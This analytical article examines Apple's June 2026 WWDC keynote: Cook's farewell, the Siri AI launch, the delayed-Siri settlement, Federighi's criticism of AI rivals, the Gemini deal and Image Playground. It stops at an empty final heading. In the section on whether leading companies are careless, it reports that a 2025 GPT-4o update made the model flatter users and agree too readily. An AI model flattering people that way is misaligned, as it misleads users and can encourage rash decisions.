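# Tim Cook's last WWDC keynote and Apple's criticism of its AI rivals, June 2026

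## The keynote of 8 June 2026 and Apple's position before it

Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), a yearly event for people who write apps for its devices, opens with a keynote presenting the software that will reach iPhones, iPads and Macs in the autumn. The keynote of 8 June 2026 was Tim Cook's last as chief executive, and more than half of it was about artificial intelligence. Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can hold a conversation like a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the same presentation, Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, accused other companies, without naming any, of pursuing AI for its own sake and leaving users to protect their own privacy.

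Apple was in a weak position to criticize its AI rivals. It had promised a much better Siri two years earlier and failed to deliver it. A month before the keynote, it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over how it had advertised the missing features.

### Who said what

The transcript of Apple's *Keynote* (2026) lists fifteen speakers in a 76-minute recording. Cook spoke first. He briefly greeted the developers, told them that the App Store now receives well over 1,000 submissions an hour, and handed over to Federighi, who spoke far more and returned between most of the later segments. Federighi announced three subjects: making the existing software work better, "trust and safety" for children, and Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features it has been building into its operating systems since 2024.

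Stacey Ford and Shubham Kedia presented the changes to Apple's existing software. Kedia covered Liquid Glass, the translucent design that Apple had introduced a year before and that some users disliked. The changes included a slider for making it clearer or more tinted. Ford said that apps would open up to 30 per cent faster. Apple measured this in its own tests on an iPhone 11 Pro Max, according to the footnotes of its press release, *WWDC26* (2026). Ford also described a rebuilt search index, the catalogue that a device keeps of everything its owner has stored on it. Siri AI depends on the index to find things.

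The children's segment came next, before anyone had said much about AI. Sumbul Ahmad Desai described the health research behind Apple's approach, and Raja Bose and Ann Thai showed new parental controls for apps, websites, contacts and screen time. None of the three mentioned a competitor.

Federighi then turned to AI, opening with his remark about companies racing ahead, and explained how the new Apple Intelligence works. It runs on the Apple Foundation Models. Apple made the 2026 generation of these AI models with Google, using technology from Gemini, Google's own family of models. Some of them run on the user's phone or computer, which Apple calls on-device processing, so that a request never leaves the device. Larger requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple designed so that it can neither keep nor read what users send. Software called the system orchestrator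 selects the models, data and app functions each request needs. Much of that data is what Apple calls personal context, meaning the contents of a user's own messages, emails, photos and apps. Federighi ended the explanation by criticizing other AI providers again, this time more specifically, saying that most of them keep users' conversations unless the user takes action.

Mike Rockwell, the vice president who runs Siri, presented Siri AI. Justin Titi demonstrated longer conversations by planning a World Cup party, and Sebastien Marineau-Mes showed the assistant answering questions about whatever the camera was pointed at. Four more presenters covered AI in particular apps: Beth Dakin on the Safari browser, passwords and messages; Cecilia Dantas on home cameras and automated tasks; Leslie Ikemoto on generated images; and Alok Deshpande on photo editing. Dakin also criticized unnamed AI browsers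 that "track your every move".

Federighi criticized rivals, Dakin did so in one aside, and Cook did not. No speaker named ChatGPT or OpenAI; reporters added those names when explaining what Siri AI would compete with. Gemini did come up, as a partner's technology and as one of the models that developers can now use in Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps.

Xcode came up in the last part of the keynote, when Federighi announced the release plans and the news for developers. Siri AI would arrive later in the year as a beta, at first only in English. It would not launch in China for the time being, or initially on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Developers could let Siri find information and carry out actions inside their apps, and could build Apple's on-device model into them.

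### Cook's farewell and the handover

Cook returned to close the keynote. He called leading Apple's teams "the honor of a lifetime", counted events like this one among the highlights of his time in the job, and said that the best was still ahead. AP's *Tim Cook unveils all-new Siri showing off new AI features at WWDC* (2026) described a long standing ovation and quoted him telling the audience that he was "deeply grateful" to have been on the journey with them. Those words are not in the transcript, so he presumably said them in person to the developers at Apple's headquarters, outside the recording. Despite AP's headline, Cook did not unveil Siri himself. As NPR's *Hey, Siri* correctly reported, he opened and closed the session and took no part in presenting the products.

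Apple (2026) had already announced in an April press release that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would become chief executive on 1 September 2026 and that Cook would become executive chairman, a role that includes dealing with policymakers around the world. The board approved the change unanimously. Cook had been chief executive since 2011, during which time Apple's market value rose from about $350 billion to $4 trillion. Ternus is a mechanical engineer who joined the company's product design team in 2001 and later oversaw the hardware of the iPhone, iPad and Mac.

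Ternus did not speak at the keynote, probably because WWDC is a software event and he ran hardware. He was due to be in charge when Siri AI came out, but he had made none of the promises about it.

### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

Apple first showed a more personal Siri at WWDC in June 2024. It was supposed to draw on the user's personal context, respond to what was on the screen and operate other apps. MacRumors' *Siri Lawsuit* (2026) describes Apple's example, in which someone asks about their mother's flight and lunch plans and Siri works out the answer from emails and text messages. Apple advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. It released the first Apple Intelligence features in October, without the new Siri.

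Apple repeatedly delayed the personal Siri features. The developer and blogger Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, links to many reports from those two years. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for months. Within weeks it moved Siri from John Giannandrea, who led its AI work, to Rockwell. At the start of December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea was leaving, in a press release included in its *Company News*. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's AI on Gemini, and by mid-February there was news of another delay.

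Meanwhile, buyers had filed a class action accusing Apple of false advertising and unfair competition (Fortune, 2026). Apple settled in May 2026 for $250 million. Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) covers all iPhone 16 models, including the 16e, and the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max. US residents qualify if they bought one of these phones in the United States between 10 June 2024, the day Apple first showed the features, and 29 March 2025. According to Kiplinger's *Some iPhone 15 and 16 Owners Could Get an Apple AI Settlement*, the settlement covers about 37 million phones.

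In July, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally approved the settlement (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The starting payment is $25 per phone, with a maximum of $95, and Apple admits no liability. Five of the plaintiffs had objected that the deal grouped together people whose claims were worth very different amounts. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the missing Siri features had the same value on every phone covered.

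Those sums depend on most people not claiming the money. The $250 million comes to less than $7 per phone if shared among all 37 million phones, before any lawyers' fees. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) notes that in November 2026 the lawyers told the court claimants would probably get at least $61 per phone. At that rate the fund could cover at most about four million phones, or roughly one in nine. Nobody has been paid yet. The final hearing is set for 24 February 2027, with payments some months later. Tsai thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who really had bought an $800 phone for features that never came, though he admitted he couldn't think of a good remedy either. A buyer can hardly return a phone a year later, long after getting rid of the old one.

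None of this proves that Apple set out to deceive anyone, and the court made no finding on that. But it is relevant to the 2026 keynote because Rockwell again presented personal context, awareness of the screen and control of apps, the core of what Apple promised in 2024. In one of his demonstrations, Siri found a friend's new address in an old message, much like the earlier demonstration with the mother's flight. The long conversations and the separate Siri app were newer.

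### What investors expected, and the share price

Apple's customers had kept buying iPhones through all this, but investors were less patient. They and analysts had pressed the company about AI on its earnings calls over the previous year, according to a CNN report carried by CP24 (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* that Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management called the event the most important WWDC ever. Munster argued that if Apple delivered on Siri, people would begin to see it as a leader in AI rather than a follower, but that if it did not, investors who had already waited two years would lose more of their patience. The bank Morgan Stanley thought the event could recast Apple as an "AI winner".

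Apple's shares opened about 2 per cent up on 8 June. They reached a record of around $317.40 during the presentation of Siri AI, then fell to close at $301.54, according to MacRumors' *AAPL Stock Slides Following WWDC, But Analysts Broadly Raise Targets* (2026). That was 1.89 per cent below the previous close and 5 per cent below the day's peak. The fall from the peak is perhaps the better measure of the disappointment. By the close on 10 June the shares had fallen to about $290.55.

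Analysts gave several reasons. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group told NPR that Apple was "ticking a box", and that after its earlier false starts he was not sure it had given people enough reason to trust it this time. Semafor pointed to the number of features that Apple had already announced and then delayed. The Miami Herald reported that Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen had hoped for closer ties between Apple's AI and other companies' apps.

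I would be wrong to read too much into one afternoon, a cautious investor might add, and the record supports that caution.

Over the past decade, Apple's shares have usually fallen on the day of the keynote, then gained about 14 per cent on average over the next three months, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures cited by the Miami Herald. Ten keynotes are a small sample, and Apple's shares rose enormously over those years anyway. But analysts did not treat the fall as a judgment on the keynote, and many raised their price targets that same week.

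### Privacy, security and safety

Coverage of the keynote used "privacy", "security" and "safety" almost interchangeably, but they mean different things. Privacy is about who can see a person's data, including the company that provides the service. Security is about whether attackers can get in. Safety is about whether using the product harms someone.

A service can do well on one count and badly on another. A chatbot company that stores every conversation behind excellent defences but lets its own staff read them has good security and poor privacy. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm is unsafe even if nobody else sees the conversation. Sometimes improving one weakens another. When a child has to ask a parent before opening a new website, the child gives up some privacy for safety, because the parent learns what the child wants to look at.

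NPR's one-line summary of its story *Hey, Siri* (Ruwitch, 2026) described Apple as "highlighting security and child safety" while criticising its AI competitors. Apple's speakers mostly used other words. They repeatedly said "privacy" when they talked about AI, and the heading for the children's segment was "trust and safety". They said little about security in the strict sense. Dakin showed a feature that automatically replaces weak or compromised passwords, and Federighi cited users' "privacy and security" when he explained why Siri AI would not initially come to iPhones in the European Union.

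Federighi contributed to the blurring too, along with journalists. He introduced the children's segment with a list of things Apple already does to keep people safe, which included encrypted messages and Safari's privacy protections alongside Crash Detection, which responds to car accidents.

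## The charge that rivals pursue "AI for the sake of AI"

Federighi made his accusation as the keynote moved from children to AI. He began by saying that AI is powerful enough to change society and that "with proper care" it can do people everywhere a lot of good. According to the keynote transcript, he then said that some "appear to be racing forward, seemingly pursuing AI, for the sake of AI", and that they were doing it "without clear regard for the people, all of us" whom AI should serve. He added that Apple's mission had always been to turn advanced technology into "helpful and intuitive products for everyone".

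He hedged the accusation four times. It applied to "some", who "appear" to be racing and are "seemingly" doing it for its own sake, without "clear" regard for people. He said only that he couldn't see much sign of regard, not that anyone lacked it. A rival would find that hard to rebut, because Apple could always reply that the rival's regard was still not clear enough.

In a press release the same day, Apple (2026) repeated Federighi's lines about its mission and what makes AI helpful almost word for word. It left out his sentence about racing, which NPR and Nolan both quoted.

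### The argument step by step

Nobody lays out premises in a product launch. But Federighi's remarks do contain an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI is powerful, so the companies that build it need to take care.
2. Some companies are racing ahead without clear regard for people.
3. Useful AI starts from the needs of the person using it.
4. Apple builds its AI that way.

He left the audience to draw the conclusion that they should prefer Apple's AI.

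Apple's rivals agree that AI should be handled carefully. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, all publish warnings about how their own models could cause harm if misused.

To show that companies are racing without regard for people, Apple would need evidence such as a product that a company released despite its own testers' doubts, or a harm that a company knew about and did not address. A list of release dates would not be enough, because how fast a company moves does not show how careful it is.

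For Federighi, starting from the user's needs meant building AI into products people already have, letting it draw on their personal context, and protecting their privacy throughout. One test could be whether people get more out of this kind of AI than out of a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT is a difficult case for him because hundreds of millions of people found uses for it, although it began in 2022 as little more than an empty text box and had no information about the user.

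Apple's technical description of its 2026 models offers some evidence that the company builds its AI around people's needs. Its first principle for responsible AI is to look for specific needs and make tools that meet them. Apple also asked human graders to compare the new models' answers with those of the previous year's models. On text prompts, they preferred the new version of its main server model 64.7 per cent of the time and the old one 8.7 per cent, and presumably had no preference on the rest. That is a big improvement, but only over Apple's own earlier work, and graders can't tell from the answers whether the software makes anyone's day easier.

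In September 2026, OpenAI complained that the arrangement that let Siri pass questions on to ChatGPT was "dramatically underperforming" and that Apple Intelligence "saw minimal usage", as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. OpenAI is not a neutral source, since it made the complaint in a filing in the SpaceXAI lawsuit and had earlier considered suing Apple over the deal, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). The complaint also concerns the older features, so it is weak evidence of how people will take to Siri AI.

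Journalists who watched the keynote disagreed about the new features. Cooper (2026), in *The Morning After*, thought Apple was trying to make AI useful rather than eye-catching. In *Apples ai promises are finally almost sort of here* (2026), The Verge's reporter called the features "unquestionably derivative", because nearly every AI company already had a similar chatbot or coding assistant. If the reporter is right, customers comparing the products would struggle to see any difference in purpose between Apple and its rivals, though Apple may have had one.

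### Who Federighi meant, and how they replied

Reporters had to guess which rivals Apple meant. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) took these to include OpenAI, Google and Meta, because all three had released AI products aggressively over the previous two years. TelecomLive's *Apple’s AI boss Craig Federighi has a message for OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) identified them as "the OpenAIs and Anthropics of the world".

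OpenAI is the safest guess, since it makes the best-known chatbot and appears on both lists. Google is a stranger guess because Federighi praised Apple's "deep collaboration" with it about a dozen sentences after the remark about racing, and it would be odd to insult a partner so soon before praising it. But Google competes as hard as anyone in AI, and nothing he said excluded it.

No public reply from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic has come to light, which isn't surprising. Federighi had named nobody, so any company that answered would have implied that the description fit it. Google also had a contract with Apple to consider.

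Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked about Apple over the summer, but not about this criticism. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI responded that it had seen no evidence for the accusation (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI says it has seen no evidence supporting Apple’s trade secret theft*). Altman wrote that he wasn't afraid of Apple but respected it very much, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026, *苹果起诉OpenAI 奥特曼：不怕苹果，但很尊重他们*).

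In August, Altman said that AI was still waiting for its iPhone moment and that he had something to learn from Apple, as Lovejoy (2026) reported in *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman*. Altman wasn't responding to the keynote, but he runs the company with the most famous AI product, and his concession that nobody had yet done for AI what Apple did for the smartphone would have helped Federighi's case.

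### Are the leading companies careless about people?

There were signs of haste in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because the ordinary users who tried the new version liked it. This is close to ideal evidence for Federighi's charge because it comes from OpenAI itself.

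Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later, though it had labelled the first release experimental. In August Reuters revealed internal guidelines at Meta that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The Meta case is the worst of these, and haste doesn't explain it, because people at the company had written the rule down and approved it.

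The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. NPR's report on the keynote noted that AI and social media companies were facing many lawsuits over harm to minors, some of them about violent or sexually graphic conversations with chatbots. Those are allegations, and some are about social media rather than AI. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a hype battle" over agents, AI tools that carry out tasks on their own. But the companies were promoting these agents to programmers and office workers, so the hype doesn't show that they were building AI for its own sake.

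The strongest evidence against this charge is how much people use these products, and for what. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, reported about 700 million weekly users by that July. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, which sounds a lot like the everyday help Apple showed in its own demonstrations. Given that use, it is hard to argue that OpenAI has built AI for AI's sake.

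But a product's popularity doesn't prove that its maker cares about people. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because the users who tried it liked it.

The leading companies also publish a good deal of safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, including unflattering ones. Google developed SynthID, a hidden watermark that identifies AI-generated images, and OpenAI recently adopted it too, according to *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing* (Weatherbed, 2026). Apple now uses SynthID itself, so at least one rival has cared enough about people to develop a safeguard that Apple uses. A sceptic could fairly reply that safety research does little good if managers then overrule it, as OpenAI's did with its testers' doubts, but that criticism applies to particular decisions.

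OpenAI describes its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, "benefits all of humanity". A company that treats a kind of AI as its goal comes closest to fitting Federighi's phrase. OpenAI would say that such a system is the best way to help people, and Federighi gave no argument against that. Companies also race to win customers before their competitors do, a motive Apple can hardly object to.

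So Federighi was right that some companies have moved too fast, and in a few cases people inside them knew it. He had much less reason to suggest that they have forgotten what AI is for.

### The features Apple advertised in 2024

MacRumors saw some irony in Apple making this charge, given its delays to Siri. One reader commented that Apple shouldn't pass off a failed launch as caution.

The objection is about advertising as much as engineering. Macworld's *Apple’s new Siri doesn’t feel very new* (2026) notes that Apple's advertisements tied the missing features to the iPhone 16 Pro. Announcing a product before it works is also a kind of racing. Stratechery's *Apple Retreats* quotes the Apple blogger John Gruber, who thought Apple had overpromised at the 2024 keynote, "if not outright lied".

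Apple's best reply is that it held back the new Siri. At the 2025 conference, Federighi told developers that the work "needed more time to reach our high quality bar". A Siri that misread people's messages or did the wrong thing in their apps could have caused real trouble on a very large number of phones. Apple accepted two years of ridicule instead, whereas OpenAI released its update despite a warning from its testers.

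That is a good defence of Apple's engineers, but it doesn't help the people who bought a phone because of the advertisements and whose complaints led to the settlement. Apple should have had clear regard for them too. Its failure to do so makes it a less credible critic of its rivals, but has no bearing on whether those rivals are careless.

### What Apple bought from Google

The agreement with Google is a more serious problem, because it concerns the products that Federighi was about to introduce. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026), the companies said that Apple would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the "most capable foundation" available.

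The companies didn't disclose the price. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple would pay $1 billion a year and a Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract instead of a licence. Bloomberg also reported that Apple would get a specially modified Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size. That would make it 60 times as large as the biggest model Apple runs on its own devices.

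After the keynote, Apple's executives were keen to explain what Gemini had supplied. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* reproduces their press talk at length. Federighi said that Apple used none of the models Google offers its own customers and none of the Gemini app's code, and that Siri's knowledge is not based on Google Search. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, then went through the five new models.

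| Model | Where it runs | Main purpose | What Apple said about Google's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General on-device tasks (3 billion parameters) | Refined with the outputs of Gemini models |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more capable devices | Expressive voices and dictation (20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time) | Refined with the outputs of Gemini models |
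| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests | Refined with the outputs of Gemini models |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing images | Refined with the outputs of Gemini models |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks with several steps | Similar in quality to the best Gemini models |

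Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) concluded that Google's contribution was distillation and that Apple had not simply adopted Gemini. That seems right for four of the models. But Subramanya did not describe the training of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the hardest requests, in the same way. He only compared its quality with Gemini's.

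Apple's technical description leaves room for Google to have played a larger role. All five models started from a common foundation before Apple specialized them, but Apple did not identify that foundation in the description. It did say it trained the models on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs and rents out. Federighi's statement that Siri AI isn't Google's assistant under another name and the companies' January statement that Apple's models would be based on Gemini could therefore both be true.

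Apple needed Google, whose faster work on AI allowed Apple to go slowly. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026) stated that Apple would not have got this far without Google and Nvidia. A MacRumors reader argued that if other companies hadn't raced ahead, Apple would have had no Gemini to use.

Investors may even have liked this. Daniel Newman, the Futurum Group analyst, told NPR that Apple was "just paying rent to Google" while other companies spent heavily on developing their own AI. In *库克告别秀，没有惊喜* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu contrasted the deal with Apple's decision in 2012 to replace Google Maps on the iPhone with its own app, which worked badly at first. Huxiu argued that this time Apple had accepted that it didn't need the strongest model as long as it controlled how people reached AI on its devices.

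Apple could answer that buying a technology doesn't commit it to the seller's priorities. On this view, Federighi was criticizing how companies use AI, and Apple has put Google's research to better use. The billion dollars a year Apple pays is also small compared with what Google spends on its data centres, so it funds little of Google's AI development.

This answer is reasonable, but if Federighi uses it, he can no longer object to companies that push for more powerful models before anyone knows what ordinary people will do with them, because Apple chose Gemini for being the most capable. He can only object to how those companies release and sell the models. Even if Apple is only a careful customer, it is also in a hurry. Reuters' *Apple bets on overdue Siri fix to close AI gap* presented the whole keynote as Apple's attempt to catch up in "the crucial AI race".

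### Photorealistic pictures of friends

Later in the same keynote, Leslie Ikemoto showed a new version of Image Playground, Apple's app for generating pictures. Her example was an invitation to a friend's birthday party. You choose a photo of the friend from your library and describe what you want, and the app produces a realistic picture of her with a cake. You then change her look to suit the party's mystery theme.

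AppleInsider's *Image Playground gets realistic AI image generation in iOS 27* explains that until then Apple had limited the app to a few styles that looked more like artwork than photographs. The limit was deliberate, and Weatherbed recalls Federighi saying two years earlier that it was important for Apple to "purvey accurate information, not fantasy" and worrying that AI would make people trust photographs less. She also noticed that in the birthday demonstration, the app changed the woman's outfit and the background when asked only to put a cake in her hands.

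Several people found the demonstration creepy. On Apple's developer forum, jouzas objected in *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent* that anyone who found a photo of them online could now make a picture of them doing anything at all, and share it with anyone. jouzas thought Apple could at least show a warning. "Anything at all" is probably too strong, since Apple describes filters for sensitive content and says it has people try to get round them in many languages. But Ikemoto didn't mention any step at which the friend agrees to the picture, and neither did Apple in its press release.

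Apple's main safeguard is the SynthID watermark, which it adds automatically to every image the app generates. The watermark is invisible, so people have to upload a picture to Gemini or Google's AI search and ask about it, which Weatherbed points out is not very intuitive. Some websites have begun to label such images automatically, but a lot of AI imagery online is still unlabeled. Even when the watermark works, viewers only learn that a picture is artificial, which is little comfort to a person who never wanted it to exist.

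The keynote also mentioned daily limits on generating images. Federighi explained that these features "rely on powerful server models", which is the reason for the limits, rather than caution. Most people who pay for extra iCloud storage get a higher limit. Huxiu took the limits as a sign that even Apple can't avoid the cost of running large models.

Apple has been stricter in its Photos app, where people edit pictures they have taken. According to *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the software there won't remove the main subject or alter the subject's face. The tool for extending a picture beyond its edges works only once per image and adds no more than 25 per cent. Apple clearly thought about what could go wrong, but these limits don't apply to Image Playground, which is where the example of the friend with the cake comes from.

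In Apple's defence, its rivals released these tools first and have often allowed more. Google and Samsung already had editing tools that let people add explosions or drug paraphernalia to their photos by describing them. Apple waited to release its own, and watermarked everything from the start. Many people will use the app as Ikemoto did, to make invitations that delight their friends.

Even so, this objection is more damaging than the other two. Apple's late Siri was an old failure, and its reliance on Google is mostly a question of who deserves the credit. Image Playground was a new product, and Apple chose to present it less than an hour after criticizing other companies for disregarding people. Amateur Photographer's *In my opinion Apple is about to take a very dangerous step* similarly complained that Apple claims to be different from other AI companies while steadily doing what they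 do.

Federighi accused rivals of neglecting "the people, all of us", but promised AI "centered around you and your needs". The difference matters little for a tool that sets reminders, but it matters for Image Playground, which affects the friend in the photo as well as the person using the phone.

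## Siri AI as a built-in assistant, and how it compares with ChatGPT

Instead of AI for its own sake, Federighi proposed building AI into the products people already use. To get help from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, you open its app, explain your situation, and take the answer back to wherever you need it. Apple wants Siri AI to be available while you read a message or look at a photo, so it can look up the background itself and complete the task in the right app. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) quotes Federighi telling reporters after the keynote that Apple did not see Siri as "a separate chatbot, an unintegrated place you go and chitchat".

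On an iPhone, Siri AI can search messages and operate apps in ways that ChatGPT can't, because Apple doesn't give other companies' apps the same access. In conversation, Siri AI is much more like ChatGPT than Federighi's description suggests, and it is worse at answering difficult questions.

### The parts of Siri AI

Siri AI finds personal information through the rebuilt search index in Spotlight, the search feature on Apple's devices. Apple calls the index semantic, which means it can match items by meaning as well as by exact wording. Indexes of this kind usually store each item as a long list of numbers, and items with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for a dessert can then find a message that only mentions cookies.

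In a side-by-side test of Siri AI and Gemini, Android Authority asked both to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text. Siri AI had to search the index for messages and emails from the right person and pick out the restaurant's name.

Content from other companies' apps shows up in this search only if the developers add it to the index. Federighi gave the example of Line, a messaging app. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported in early July that this had started working in the third test version of iOS 27, the iPhone's new operating system.

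Siri AI can also use whatever is on the screen. In the keynote, Rockwell opened a photo of a beach and asked "Where is this exactly?", and Siri identified Natural Bridges State Beach in Santa Cruz. He didn't have to describe or upload the photo. On a Mac, Titi selected three quotes for a shed, each laid out differently, and asked Siri to compare them. Siri put the comparison in a table.

To act inside an app, Siri AI uses the "app toolbox", a catalogue of what the installed apps can do. Developers write the entries for their own apps. The maker of a calendar app, for instance, can list "create an event" with the details the app needs, such as a title and a time, and Siri AI fills in those details from what the user said. Apple (2026) says the toolbox and the Spotlight index work entirely on the device.

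For general questions, Siri AI searches the web, and one of Apple's server models writes an answer from the results. Apple calls this "broad world knowledge". ChatGPT does much the same when it searches the web.

The system orchestrator has to make these parts work together, and one of Rockwell's requests shows why that is hard. He had asked about the beach, which has a natural rock arch, and then had Siri find his friend Jeff's new address in an old message. Next he said, "Give me directions to the arch with a stop at Jeff's." The orchestrator had to connect "the arch" with the beach in the photo and "Jeff's" with the address in the message, then give Maps both places in the right order.

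A mistake at any of those three points would have spoiled the route. In a hypothetical case where each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request would work only about 86% of the time. This helps explain why Apple could have had most of the pieces in 2024 and still not have had a product it could release.

### The World Cup watch party

In his main demonstration, Titi used Siri AI for a longer task, planning a whole evening in one conversation. He wanted to invite friends to watch Brazil play Morocco. Apple didn't say which part of Siri AI handled each request, but its description of the parts makes that fairly easy to work out.

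| What Titi asked for | What Siri AI used | What a chatbot with web search, but no access to the phone, could do |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule for the World Cup's opening weekend | The web | The same |
| Iconic dishes from Brazil and Morocco | The web and a language model, with pictures in the answer | The same |
| "That dessert Maria mentioned recently" | Personal context: it found her message about coconut cookies | Nothing, until Titi looked up the message and typed in the answer |
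| One menu that brings it all together | A language model, working from the conversation so far | The same, once it had the cookies |
| A message to the "Goal Chasers" group chat, including the menu | An action in the Messages app | Write the text, for Titi to copy and send himself |

Maria is Titi's daughter, and her dessert is the best part of the demonstration. He didn't tell Siri whether she had mentioned it in a message, an email or a note, or when. Siri searched the phone and showed her message in the conversation, so he could see that the answer was right. A chatbot without access to the phone might have suggested a good dessert, but not the one she had mentioned.

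Siri also let Titi check the group message it had prepared. He read it through and pointed out that he could edit it before approving it. This is a sensible precaution for any AI that can write to a person's friends.

The screen played no obvious part in any of this, and a chatbot could have handled three of the five requests without help. With ChatGPT, Titi would have had to search Messages for the cookies, type a few words, and later paste the menu into the group chat, which might have taken a minute or two. Apple's case for a built-in assistant depends on there being a great many small jobs like this, including ones people skip today because they take an extra minute.

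The keynote was a recording, so viewers saw Siri get everything right. But Tom's Guide describes a similar demonstration that Rockwell gave the reporters afterwards. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri looked that up on the web.

### How Federighi explained the Siri app

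When Rockwell swiped down on that last answer, it opened in the new Siri app. This was awkward for Federighi, who had told Tom's Guide a year earlier that the delayed Siri "wasn't about us building a chatbot" and that Apple didn't want to send people into "some chat experience in order to get things done".

The Siri app looks much like a chatbot app. Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, describes a text box, a way to attach images and files, and a menu of past conversations, which Apple syncs through iCloud. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* says that anyone who has used ChatGPT or Gemini will find the app instantly familiar.

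Federighi said the app is mainly for returning to earlier conversations, which people might want to continue or check later. He said that Apple "did go back and forth" about the best way to let them do this, and decided that the most natural place to look would be an app on the home screen. He still sees the conversations as an extension of whatever the person was already doing on the device.

This fits the demonstrations, in which Titi and Rockwell both began with a quick question and moved into a longer conversation only when they wanted more. It also fits the narrower of Federighi's two remarks from 2025, since users don't have to open the Siri app to set a reminder or find a photo.

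But Rockwell also told the keynote audience that they could use the app to "kick off" a new conversation, and anyone who does that is using a chatbot. Titi recommended Siri AI for detailed plans, creative brainstorming and feedback on documents, all of which people were already asking ChatGPT for. Apple has built a chatbot, and Federighi would have lost little by saying that the company had changed its mind. His better point is that Siri AI is more than a chatbot.

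### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can reach

That point depends on what other companies' assistants can do, and by June 2026 they could do much more than chat. In 2025 OpenAI began letting people connect ChatGPT to their Gmail, calendars and online files, and Anthropic did the same for Claude. OpenAI also let companies such as Spotify and Canva build apps that run inside ChatGPT. Google already ran many people's email, calendars and photo libraries, so it could connect Gemini to them more easily. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional setting that lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, photos and search history together.

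These connections mostly reach information that companies store on their servers. On an iPhone, Apple keeps each app's data separate and offers no general way for an outside app to read someone's conversations in Messages. ChatGPT could not have found Maria's cookies there, however good its model was. Macs are less strict, and Anthropic has offered a Mac extension that lets Claude read and send iMessages if the user agrees.

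The result of Titi's demonstration depended on how his daughter had sent her message. If she had emailed him at a Gmail address, ChatGPT could probably have found the cookies too, provided he had connected the account. Siri AI would have missed them if she had used a messaging app whose developer hadn't added it to Spotlight's index.

Gemini is the hardest rival to fit into Federighi's contrast. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* found that Siri's real advantage over Gemini was being "baked into iOS". That is true on an iPhone, where Gemini is just another app. But Google builds Gemini into Android phones, where users can open it over another app, ask about what is on the screen and have it send a text. Apple's integration may still be better.

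TechRadar's reviewer was more persuasive about simplicity. Users never see the names of Apple's models, and the reviewer came to enjoy not having to pick a model or mode. Someone who wants the strongest model for a hard question might like that less.

Apple's rivals have advantages too. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review published in September, Viticci (2026) lists memory, connections to web-based apps and long-running tasks among the features that readers could expect from OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants. A long-running task is one that an AI keeps working on by itself, such as researching a subject and writing it up. Viticci, who runs the Apple site MacStories and relies on such assistants for his work, thought Siri AI had very little in common with them. ChatGPT and Claude also work on Windows and Android, whereas Siri AI requires a recent Apple device.

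### ChatGPT inside Siri

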